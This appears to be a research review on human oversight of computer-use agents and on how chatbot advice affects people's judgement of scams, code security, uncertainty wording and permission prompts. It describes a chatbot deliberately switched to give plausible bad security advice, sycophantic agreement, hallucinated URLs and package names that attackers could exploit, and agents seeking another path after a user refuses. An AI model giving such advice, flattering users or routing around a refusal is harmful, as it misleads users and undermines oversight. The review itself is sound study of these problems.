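Yet people seemed to notice less manipulation when they oversaw the agent. They said they had seen nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. That difference could be chance, but their explanations also suggest they noticed less. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

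Both results make sense given how people supervised. They often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided traps they hadn't recognised. Stopping had no downside for them in the experiment, whereas at home it would leave the shopping undone. Operator also contributed to these results. The researchers chose it because it had avoided the most traps by itself, and people almost always looked closely when it asked for confirmation at sensitive points.

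*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising a live web agent in an experiment with 48 people. The agent took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) described setting limits in advance and planning the work with the agent, as well as watching it run and reviewing the result.

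## Does a chatbot's advice help people judge threats?

When someone asks a chatbot whether a text message is a scam, good advice can confirm a correct suspicion or clear up a false alarm, but bad advice can lead them to drop a correct suspicion. An experiment in which the advice is always correct can't measure this harm, so it will tend to make advisers look better than they are.

### Correct advice helps people considerably

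*Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents SmishX, a system that examines a text message roughly as a security analyst would. It follows the link to its final destination, looks up the domain's history and compares the site with the brand's real one. It then gives the user a verdict, a short explanation and some advice. Its verdicts were correct for 98.8% of 1,200 real messages.

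The researchers asked 125 people to judge ten messages each, before and after reading SmishX's explanation. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. People aged 65 or over, who made up 40% of the sample, did about as well as the rest. After reading the explanations, participants caught 97.1% of phishing messages, up from 83.0%, and wrongly flagged 11.5% of genuine ones, down from 40.6%. SmishX was right about all ten messages, so every remaining mistake came from someone overruling correct advice. Most of these people were too cautious, often because a genuine message contained a shortened link.

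Gains were smaller in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), where 34 people judged three emails alone and three with a chatbot. They caught 91.2% of the phishing emails without the chatbot and 94.2% with it, a difference of only one or two emails. The answers people changed show the chatbot's influence more clearly. People corrected 14 wrong judgements after good advice and abandoned three right ones after bad advice. They ignored good advice eight times.

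In a harder task, 24 people with computing backgrounds looked for attacks in records of network traffic. They caught 58.5% alone and 75.0% with a chatbot that caught 50% by itself. This suggests that a person and a chatbot can do better together than either does alone. However, everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

A chatbot can also help by warning people early. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a detector that follows a conversation as it develops. In 69% of the cases where people correctly recognised a scam, the detector had recognised it earlier in the conversation. People chose a safe action after 86.7% of its 270 scam warnings, though they did not fully agree with about a third of the warnings. Some would presumably have acted safely without a warning.

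People's ratings of AI advice are a poor guide to how much it helps them. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), young people rated AI help in judging job scams as less helpful than others did, but those who received it still judged the scams more accurately than those who did not.

### Wrong advice can undo a correct judgement

Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 50 new people and added an eleventh message, a phishing attempt that the explanation called legitimate. At first, 24 people recognised it as phishing, but 18 of them changed their minds after reading the explanation.

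| Messages | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with correct advice | 70.6% | 94.0% |
| One with wrong advice | 48% | 12% |
| All eleven | 68.5% | 86.5% |

The last row is calculated from the other two, and the 12% assumes that nobody who was fooled at first switched to the right answer. Average accuracy rose by 18 percentage points, but the average hides that the advice made people much more likely to be fooled by the one message it got wrong.

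With one message and 24 people who could be misled, the true share who would be misled could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 90%. But Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 489 people. Advice about the specific email helped more than generic tips, but mistakes in that advice could lower people's accuracy.

Research on lie detection also suggests that people's accuracy depends largely on how accurate their adviser is. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) scored people and models on the chance that they would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.76 with help from a model that scored 0.90 alone, and 0.57 with help from one that scored 0.54. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), when people were not told how good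 their adviser was, a poor one made them less accurate than they were alone. Their accuracy recovered once the researchers told them.

People who use AI may also stop admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment outside security that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and willingness to admit ignorance was 44% without AI and 3% with it. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy with AI only to 16% and willingness to admit ignorance only to 8%. In security, this effect could be harmful because uncertainty often prompts people to phone the bank before clicking.

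In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in only 9% of trials and rejected correct advice more often. But the 9% seems to be 143 cases out of all 1,592 participants, some of whom may never have received wrong advice, so it isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 18 out of 24. Effort may also affect whether people accept wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

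### A chatbot that changed what people looked at

Advice can also change individual judgments even when a study finds no overall effect. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025), 295 people judged four emails, and 140 of these people used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had chosen two emails that the model had already labelled correctly and two that it had labelled wrongly. Accuracy was 72.5% without the chatbot and 70.8% with it.

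| Email | Model's label in advance | Right without chatbot | Right with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Netflix message | Correct | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Genuine personal story | Correct | 58.5% | 62.2% |
| Genuine Amazon message | Wrong | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| Spam offering remote work | Wrong | 95.5% | 96.8% |

Morales Flores and colleagues report that people agreed with the chatbot even when it was wrong, but the results for the job email cast doubt on this. In the answer the researchers recorded in advance, the model labelled that email legitimate. Yet 96.8% of people with the chatbot recognised it as spam, and 88.6% agreed with what the chatbot told them. Both figures can hardly be true if the chatbot was calling the email legitimate, so it probably gave many of them a different answer. The Amazon email is the only one where the chatbot may have done harm, and the difference there could be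 due to chance.

With the chatbot, the reasons people gave for their verdicts changed more than their accuracy did. Without it, 89.7% mentioned the sender when explaining their verdict on the Netflix email, and 76.1% mentioned the link. With it, 45.0% mentioned the sender and 32.1% the link, while the share who mentioned the email's content rose from 20.0% to 62.9%. This did no harm with the Netflix email, a crude fake that almost everyone recognised. But a well-written fake could fool people who judge by content, and the link's domain might then be the only clue.

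The wording of a question can also affect how well a chatbot spots phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding and colleagues (2026) found that models caught more phishing emails when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its intention, and false alarms did not increase. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, caught 97.25% of phishing emails in the larger dataset with no false alarms.

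### When being right 95% of the time is not enough

Suppose a careful woman asks a chatbot about 1,000 messages, 40 of them dangerous. The numbers here are invented. Without the chatbot, she would stop 32 of the dangerous messages and reject 96 of the 960 safe ones. The chatbot is right 95% of the time, calling 20 dangerous messages safe and 30 safe ones dangerous. Each threat she misses costs her $500, and each safe message she rejects costs her $5 in lost time.

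| What she does | Threats missed | Safe messages rejected | Right overall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 8 | 96 | 89.6% | $4,480 |
| Always follows the chatbot | 20 | 30 | 95.0% | $10,150 |
| Rejects a message if either is suspicious | 4 | 123 | 87.3% | $2,615 |

Following the chatbot makes her right more often but more than doubles her losses, because the mistakes it prevents are less damaging than the ones it causes. She loses least when she uses the chatbot only to raise her suspicion, never to lower it, even though this gives her the lowest overall accuracy. That result assumes that her mistakes and the chatbot's are unrelated. If the chatbot also missed all eight threats that she misses, she would catch no additional threats and would lose slightly more than if she judged alone.

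Most people neither always follow advice nor always ignore it. Let *a* be the share of threats a person would catch alone and *m* the share that the chatbot calls safe. Let *s* be the chance that false reassurance makes her drop a correct suspicion, and *w* the chance that a correct warning persuades her when she would otherwise have missed the threat. If their mistakes are unrelated, advice lowers her catch rate when

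*a* × *m* × *s* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*) × *w*.

The left side is the share of threats she stops catching because of the advice, and the right side is the share she starts catching. In the example, *a* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.5. If *s* is 0.75, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and *w* is 0.9, she misses 12 threats she would have caught alone and catches about four she would have missed. The advice would help her catch more threats overall only if the chatbot missed fewer than about 23% of them. For someone who catches 95% alone, the limit is about 6%.

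The best model in Heiding and colleagues' test missed fewer than 3% of phishing emails, so it would help both of these people with ordinary phishing. It might not help with messages that attackers write to get past it. People who ask for advice are often already suspicious, so *a* is higher for the messages they ask about than for their email in general. They therefore have less to gain from a correct warning and more to lose from false reassurance.

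### Fifteen people and a chatbot that turned bad

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) at the universities of Waterloo and Guelph tested whether people would notice if an adviser became actively harmful. They told 15 participants, none of them security professionals, that the study was a trial of a new security chatbot. The participants had to set up a simulated Windows computer, presented to them as a work-from-home laptop. Their five tasks were choosing a password, configuring the firewall, setting up antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock.

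For the first three tasks, the chatbot used a model trained to give sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model trained to give bad advice with plausible reasons. The order of the tasks varied, so six people received bad advice on each task.

Eight people followed all of the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Lit and colleagues also report that people completed 16 of the 30 affected tasks using bad advice. These counts don't quite match, because eight people following two pieces of advice each and four following one each would make 20 tasks. The count of 16 may leave out tasks that people said they had not finished.

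The table shows how many people trusted the chatbot while it was giving bad advice. Two of the 30 ratings are missing.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Loosen the network settings | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use a very short password or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
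| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Familiarity seems to explain much of the pattern. Most people understand why an unlocked screen is risky, so they could compare that advice with what they already knew. Fewer know that antivirus programs can interfere with each other, and the chatbot's argument that a second program might catch what the first missed sounded sensible. Passwords were an exception. People know a lot about them, but several still accepted the claim that long passwords were outdated. Lit and colleagues suggest that people are so used to password rules changing that this sounded like another change.

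People often followed the chatbot's instructions even when they distrusted them. One participant, who had never configured a firewall, did so despite having "little confidence in their correctness". People also tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly told them where to find a setting. But accurate directions to the screen-lock menu aren't evidence that turning the lock off is wise.

With only 15 people, the true share who would follow at least some of the bad advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The comparisons between tasks rest on six people each, so they are suggestive at best. The experiment also made people unusually likely to comply. They had no internet access to check the advice, the instructions told them to act on it, and mistakes on the simulated laptop had no consequences for them. Some might have chosen a weak password or left the drive unencrypted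 anyway, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot to test this.

The study is therefore better evidence of how people come to follow bad advice than of how often they do. The chatbot ran on a small model and sometimes couldn't justify its recommendations, which made at least one person suspicious. A more capable model could probably produce more convincing arguments for the same advice.

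### Programmers get working code, but not safer code

Programmers often get security advice as code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. According to the review in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced safer code.

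Other early experiments were less worrying. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, with 58 students, the assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. In the other, with 25 people, the assistant improved security on the more complex problems.

Their own experiment involved 44 professional developers, who each did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and one without. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a Gmail inbox with the user's permission. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

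None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for example, nobody's code checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, which could let an attacker impersonate it. Copilot made no significant difference to any type of mistake. Because every program failed the overall standard, that result can't show whether Copilot made code slightly more or less secure. But Copilot doubled the number of working programs in the Gmail task, and insecure code is more likely to reach users if it works.

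Few developers recognised the problem. They rated their own code as insecure in eight of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and three of the 44 done with it. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding, but it could be chance. Overconfidence was common with and without Copilot, so the assistant can't be the main cause.

Copilot could have helped more if people had asked it about security. The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but only two deliberately raised it in their prompts. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices, it fixed 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing name checks. It did not fix the main weaknesses in the Gmail task and offered no advice on several of them. Asking for a security review is therefore worthwhile, but code may still be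 unsafe even if the review finds no problems.

### Wrong login pages and invented software

People also ask chatbots for facts, such as where to log in to their bank. They may have no suspicions of their own to weigh against the answer. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked a language model for the login pages of 50 brands. The brands did not control 34% of the 131 web addresses the model gave. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered or inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

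No attacker had to deceive the model for this to happen. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) points out that a criminal could, however, register one of the unclaimed addresses and wait for a chatbot to send people there. Netcraft's test measured this opportunity but did not count victims. The 34% is a share of the addresses, not of users' questions, so a user's chance of receiving a wrong address could be higher or lower.

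Programmers face a similar risk when an assistant recommends a software package that doesn't exist. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites work by the security researcher Lanyado, who found that assistants invent package names and that developers install packages later registered under those names. An attacker could register such a name to distribute malicious code.

In another case that Netcraft investigated, attackers published a fake programming interface for the Solana blockchain and used invented documentation and copied profiles to make it look genuine. At least five developers built it into live projects, according to The National CIO Review's *Large Language Models Are Fueling a New Wave of Phishing Attacks*. Some of these projects appeared to involve AI coding tools, so an assistant may have passed on the malicious code, but the developers could also have found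 it themselves.

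## Should an assistant reassure, warn or say how sure it is?

Suppose a bookkeeper receives an invoice for $4,800 from a regular supplier. The amount matches an order, but the bank account is new and the email came from an address the supplier has never used. She asks an assistant whether to pay.

The assistant might offer reassurance by telling her the invoice is safe. It might use blanket caution, attaching the same warning to every invoice whatever the evidence. Or it might use calibrated caution, giving the chance of fraud, the reasons for suspicion and a check that would settle the matter.

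| Manner | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Reassurance | This looks fine. It's from your usual supplier and the amount matches your order, so you can pay it. |
| Blanket caution | Invoices can be fraudulent and I can make mistakes. Always verify payment details before you pay. |
| Calibrated caution | There's roughly a 30% chance that this is fraud. The amount matches your order, but the account and the sender's address are both new. Call the supplier on the number from an older invoice and ask for the account number. |

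The 30% is well calibrated if about 30% of the invoices that the assistant describes this way turn out to be fraudulent.

### What each reply is worth

A warning tells the user something only if it appears more often on dangerous messages than on safe ones. If *f* is the share of fraudulent invoices that trigger the warning and *g* the share of genuine ones that do, then

odds of fraud after the warning = odds before × *f* / *g*.

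Suppose that 2% of invoices are fraudulent, and that a new account together with a new address appears on 80% of the fraudulent ones and 4% of the genuine ones. The combination is 20 times as common on fraudulent invoices, so seeing it raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 29%. Blanket caution appears on every invoice, so it leaves the chance at 2%, and each repetition makes the bookkeeper less likely to read the next warning. Still, blanket caution never labels a fraudulent invoice as safe, and it may remind a new employee of a check she would have forgotten.

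Whether she should check the invoice depends on the cost of checking and the possible loss, as well as the chance of fraud. If a phone call takes ten minutes and her time is worth $30 an hour, the call costs $5. Assuming it would expose any fraud, it is worth making whenever the chance of losing $4,800 is above about 0.1%. She should therefore call even if the assistant is 99% sure that the invoice is genuine. She could make a bad decision if she took even a perfectly calibrated "almost certainly genuine" as permission to pay, so suggesting the call may matter more than giving the probability.

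Correct reassurance is valuable because people reject many genuine messages. In the SmishX experiment, correct explanations greatly reduced these mistakes, but a wrong one led most of the people who had recognised a phishing message to stop suspecting it. Reassurance is safer when it comes with a reason that the user can check quickly. For example, an assistant could say "The account number matches your last six payments", which takes seconds to confirm, rather than just "This looks fine".

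The SmishX experiment measured security decisions, but most experiments on how an assistant should communicate have used medical or general-knowledge questions. Applying their results to invoices and links therefore takes some extrapolation.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time, and they could also look things up elsewhere. For one group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but…". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

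| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. People who had no AI and looked things up for themselves did best, answering about three-quarters of the questions correctly, while the AI search engine was no better than a coin toss. Anything that made people rely on it less would have improved their answers, which explains how a random hedge could help.

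First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of the system as a whole. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge were right 33.0% of the time. In the first-person group, the figure was 52.0% for answers with a hedge and 43.6% for answers without one. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on answers without a hedge. Kim and colleagues treat this breakdown as exploratory because they had not planned it.

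The same figures give a rough idea of when indiscriminate hedging stops being useful. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3.7 points when the AI was right. If the AI is right with probability *q*, the net effect is

8.4 × (1 − *q*) − 3.7 × *q*,

which is positive only when *q* is below about 70%. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. These limits are imprecise and leave out the spillover, but they suggest that hedging everything mainly helps the users of a poor assistant. Good security advisers are right far more often than 70% of the time. In security, though, missing a threat usually costs much more than an unnecessary check, so a hedge could be worthwhile even if it lowered the share of right answers.

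Some people responded to first-person hedges by checking the answers. They said they had searched the internet for 34.1% of the answers with such a hedge and 23.0% of those without. People who saw the hedges were also less willing to use the system again, rating their intention at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw none. A company that makes its assistant more candid about uncertainty may therefore lose users to a competitor whose assistant sounds more certain.

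### Later tests found less benefit

Later research has been less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays on 192 people, using medical questions adapted from the same collection that Kim and colleagues used. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw each doubtful word tinted red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

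None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The tinted words made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram made them less confident in their own answers, yet they also did less checking online. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking, as a user might rely on a security assistant's risk score beside every link. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the amount of detail may not have caused these effects.

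Explaining the reasons for doubt may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people saw an explanation of an AI system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The explanations had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their own decisions, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. People were slightly more confident when the system's stated certainty was high.

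### What readers infer from an answer

An assistant's wording can also hide the underlying model's uncertainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared three older models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. A model's confidence here is the probability it assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. Across the experiments, 301 people each read a model's explanations for 40 quiz questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

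The models' own confidence had a 75% to 78% chance of being higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one. For the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the chance was about 59% or 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers.

In a second set of experiments, 179 of these people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence closely matched the certainty the answer expressed. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on that task with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of certainty. A long explanation of why an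 invoice is genuine could therefore reassure the bookkeeper without making her better at spotting a fake.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' estimates became noticeably more accurate, which is good evidence for calibrated wording, although nobody in the experiment used an assistant that always matched its words to its confidence. But the answers people chose in the multiple-choice tests did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across these tests, when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

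The bookkeeper is better placed than the quiz participants because she can phone the supplier. None of these experiments tested a reply that gave both the chance of error and a specific check that would settle the question. The case for including the check in calibrated caution therefore rests on reasoning. Researchers could easily test it by including the check in only some replies.

The wording an assistant uses to say how sure it is also affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". A percentage would express the assistant's confidence more precisely, but Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical expressions of uncertainty.

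### Hedging can leave the decision to someone who can't judge

A reply such as "I can't be certain, so use your judgement" is honest, but it helps only users who have good judgement and know when to trust it. Research on security decisions suggests that many people do not know when to trust their own judgement.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises a 2016 survey experiment in which 600 people each judged 16 emails and rated their confidence. Eighty percent were overconfident, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) found a modest link between confidence and accuracy. People were about nine points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they had classified an email correctly.

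Voices may be harder to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to recordings from phone-scam scenarios and tried to tell AI voices from human ones. They were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, yet 47% were "very confident" in at least five of their decisions. The study tested whether people could recognize an AI voice, not whether they could recognize a scam, but someone who relies on how a caller sounds could make the same mistake.

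None of these experiments varied what an assistant told people, but they do show why a vague hedge can shift responsibility without reducing risk. If the assistant can't tell whether an invoice is genuine, the bookkeeper probably can't tell by looking at it either, so a phone call would help her more than a second look.

### Standing disclaimers

Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept chatbots' wrong answers uncritically, even though all the major platforms display a permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. A notice shown only once may be even less effective, since most people who got one in the HAT-Lab experiment did not report noticing it.

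A more visible disclaimer might make people more sceptical of an AI without making them better at judging its answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images. A persistent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a third measure each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But the measures generally did not make people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and in some conditions people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly rejecting its advice.

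This is roughly what you would expect from a notice that is identical on right and wrong answers. Such a notice can lower trust in every answer, which helps if people trust the assistant too much, but it can't show them which ones to doubt. It can also backfire, since some HAT-Lab participants took warnings as a sign of a well-run system.

People may also discount a caution that seems to serve the company. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought that the search engine hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Most participants read the hedges more charitably, as a sign that the system couldn't answer a question or that the question was hard. But the hedges appeared on only half the answers, and people can more easily dismiss a notice as legal boilerplate if it never changes.

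Making a warning more forceful does not reliably help. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, people read ten statements, each with an invented AI verdict on whether it was true and a confidence level. They wrongly rejected confident verdicts that someone was lying. The experiment concerned lie detection, but a user might react the same way to a blunt claim that her regular supplier is a fraud. If the assistant gave her the new account number and a way to check it, she could at least confirm the suspicion herself.

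### How people question assistants in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used records of ordinary conversations to study what people do after an assistant hedges. They analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people shared publicly or donated. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model labelled each reply as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it.

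Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. When an answer suggested verification, both ratios were more than 20% higher. In technical conversations, expressed uncertainty was associated with slightly more checking and less challenging, which may mean that users there respond to a hedge more by asking questions than by arguing.

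These associations don't show that hedges cause people to check. Assistants probably hedge more on difficult questions, which people might question anyway. The records also contain only what users typed next, so someone who phoned her bank would count as accepting the answer. The study did not look at security decisions. A single human coder checked samples of the labels.

Excessive caution seems to provoke resistance. After a refusal, the ratio of challenging to accepting was about twice as high as otherwise, and nearly three times as high in conversations where people were looking for information. Some of those refusals may have been justified, but a user who has to argue with an assistant about harmless requests may be more inclined to argue when the assistant is right.

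Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers referred to an outside authority, such as research or experts, while only 1.33% included a web address. Correcting for their detector's mistakes lowers the first figure to about 21%, and some links may be missing from the saved records, but the gap is still large. A reply that cites "your bank's security policy" could sound like a finding even though it gives the user no source to check.

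### Warmth and flattery

A friendly tone can make a reply more persuasive without changing its content. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered about half of them correctly. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!". Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

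When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person would choose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, though the true increase could plausibly range from under 10% to almost fourfold. The effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large. The data therefore don't show that warmth is especially persuasive when the chatbot is wrong, and it may make people agree more in both cases. People's accuracy did not clearly fall with the warm version, partly because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

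Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Checking depended far more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. If people making security decisions behave similarly, the wording of a single reply may affect only those who check some of the time.

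Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy either. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up support for the wrong answer. Similarly, if a bookkeeper calls the phone number printed on a fraudulent invoice, the scammer may answer and confirm the new bank account. Telling her to use the number from an older invoice is therefore much more useful than telling her to "verify" the details.

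An assistant can also flatter users by agreeing with them. Suppose the bookkeeper asks, "This is just the supplier's new account, right?" If the assistant tends to agree with whatever she suggests, it would say yes to a fake invoice about as often as to a genuine one. Its answer would be worthless as evidence, but she would still feel she had a second opinion. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) mentions flattering language as one way language models cause misplaced reliance, but its experiments did not test this. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot praised the question, not the user's opinion. Comparing replies to neutral and leading questions about the same scam would measure the effect directly.

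### What one developer advises

Microsoft's design guidance cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues and recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…". It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance "can backfire" and tells designers to test them with the product's actual users.

The advice to test is sound, especially given the later results. But Kim and colleagues tested only verbal hedges, so their experiment doesn't support the example that uses a percentage. The guidance also addresses AI products in general. A security assistant that followed only this pattern would tell the bookkeeper that it was unsure about the invoice, but not how to check whether the invoice was genuine.

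### Adding doubt only when trust is high

An assistant could also reserve its caution for moments when the user seems too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10.

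Doctors who had initially disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. The researchers had the AI add one or two reasons why it might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. At those moments, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task.

Adding counterarguments to every answer helped less. In the version with an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counterarguments than when they never did. The researchers suggest that people examine counterarguments less closely when they always appear, which is also the usual objection to adding warnings to everything. When trust was low, it also helped to give reasons for the AI's answer, which made people less likely to reject it when it was correct.

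The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each, and the method would be hard to apply to security. It relied on people reporting, after every problem, how much they trusted the AI. The researchers' best method for estimating trust from the interactions alone had a correlation of only about 0.5 with what people reported. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas someone who pays a fake invoice may not find out for weeks.

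Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a delay without added arguments. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision, and this too reduced overreliance.

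## When is it worth interrupting the user?

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a ten-second wait. If an agent imposed a wait of that length before each of 300 actions, its user would spend 50 minutes waiting, nearly all of it for safe actions. An interruption is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes, and a short calculation can show roughly when it does.

### A rule for one prompt

A permission prompt prevents harm only when the action is dangerous and the user stops it. Let *p* be the chance that the action is dangerous, *h* the chance that the user stops it if it is, and *L* the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. On average, the prompt prevents a loss of *p* × *h* × *L*.

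The prompt also has costs. It takes some of the user's time, *c*, whether or not the action is dangerous, and she may refuse a safe action by mistake. If she refuses a share *f* of safe actions and each mistaken refusal costs *W*, the prompt is worth showing when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*.

This resembles Herley's test for whether to read a warning, but it applies to the designer's decision to show one. So *c* includes the time the user loses by breaking off from other work, even if she approves the request without reading it. The catch rate should count only refusals that prevent the harm. Salerno and colleagues note that agents try to find another path after a refusal, so a single refusal may not prevent it.

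Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and would destroy 20,000 minutes of work, about eight working weeks. The average loss is then two minutes per action. Suppose also that each prompt takes the user 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) and that she never refuses a safe action. The prompt is then worth showing if she catches more than 10% of dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in a session, which would save an average of 0.34 minutes per prompt. After 50 or more prompts they caught 5%, which would save 0.10 minutes, less than the prompt takes.

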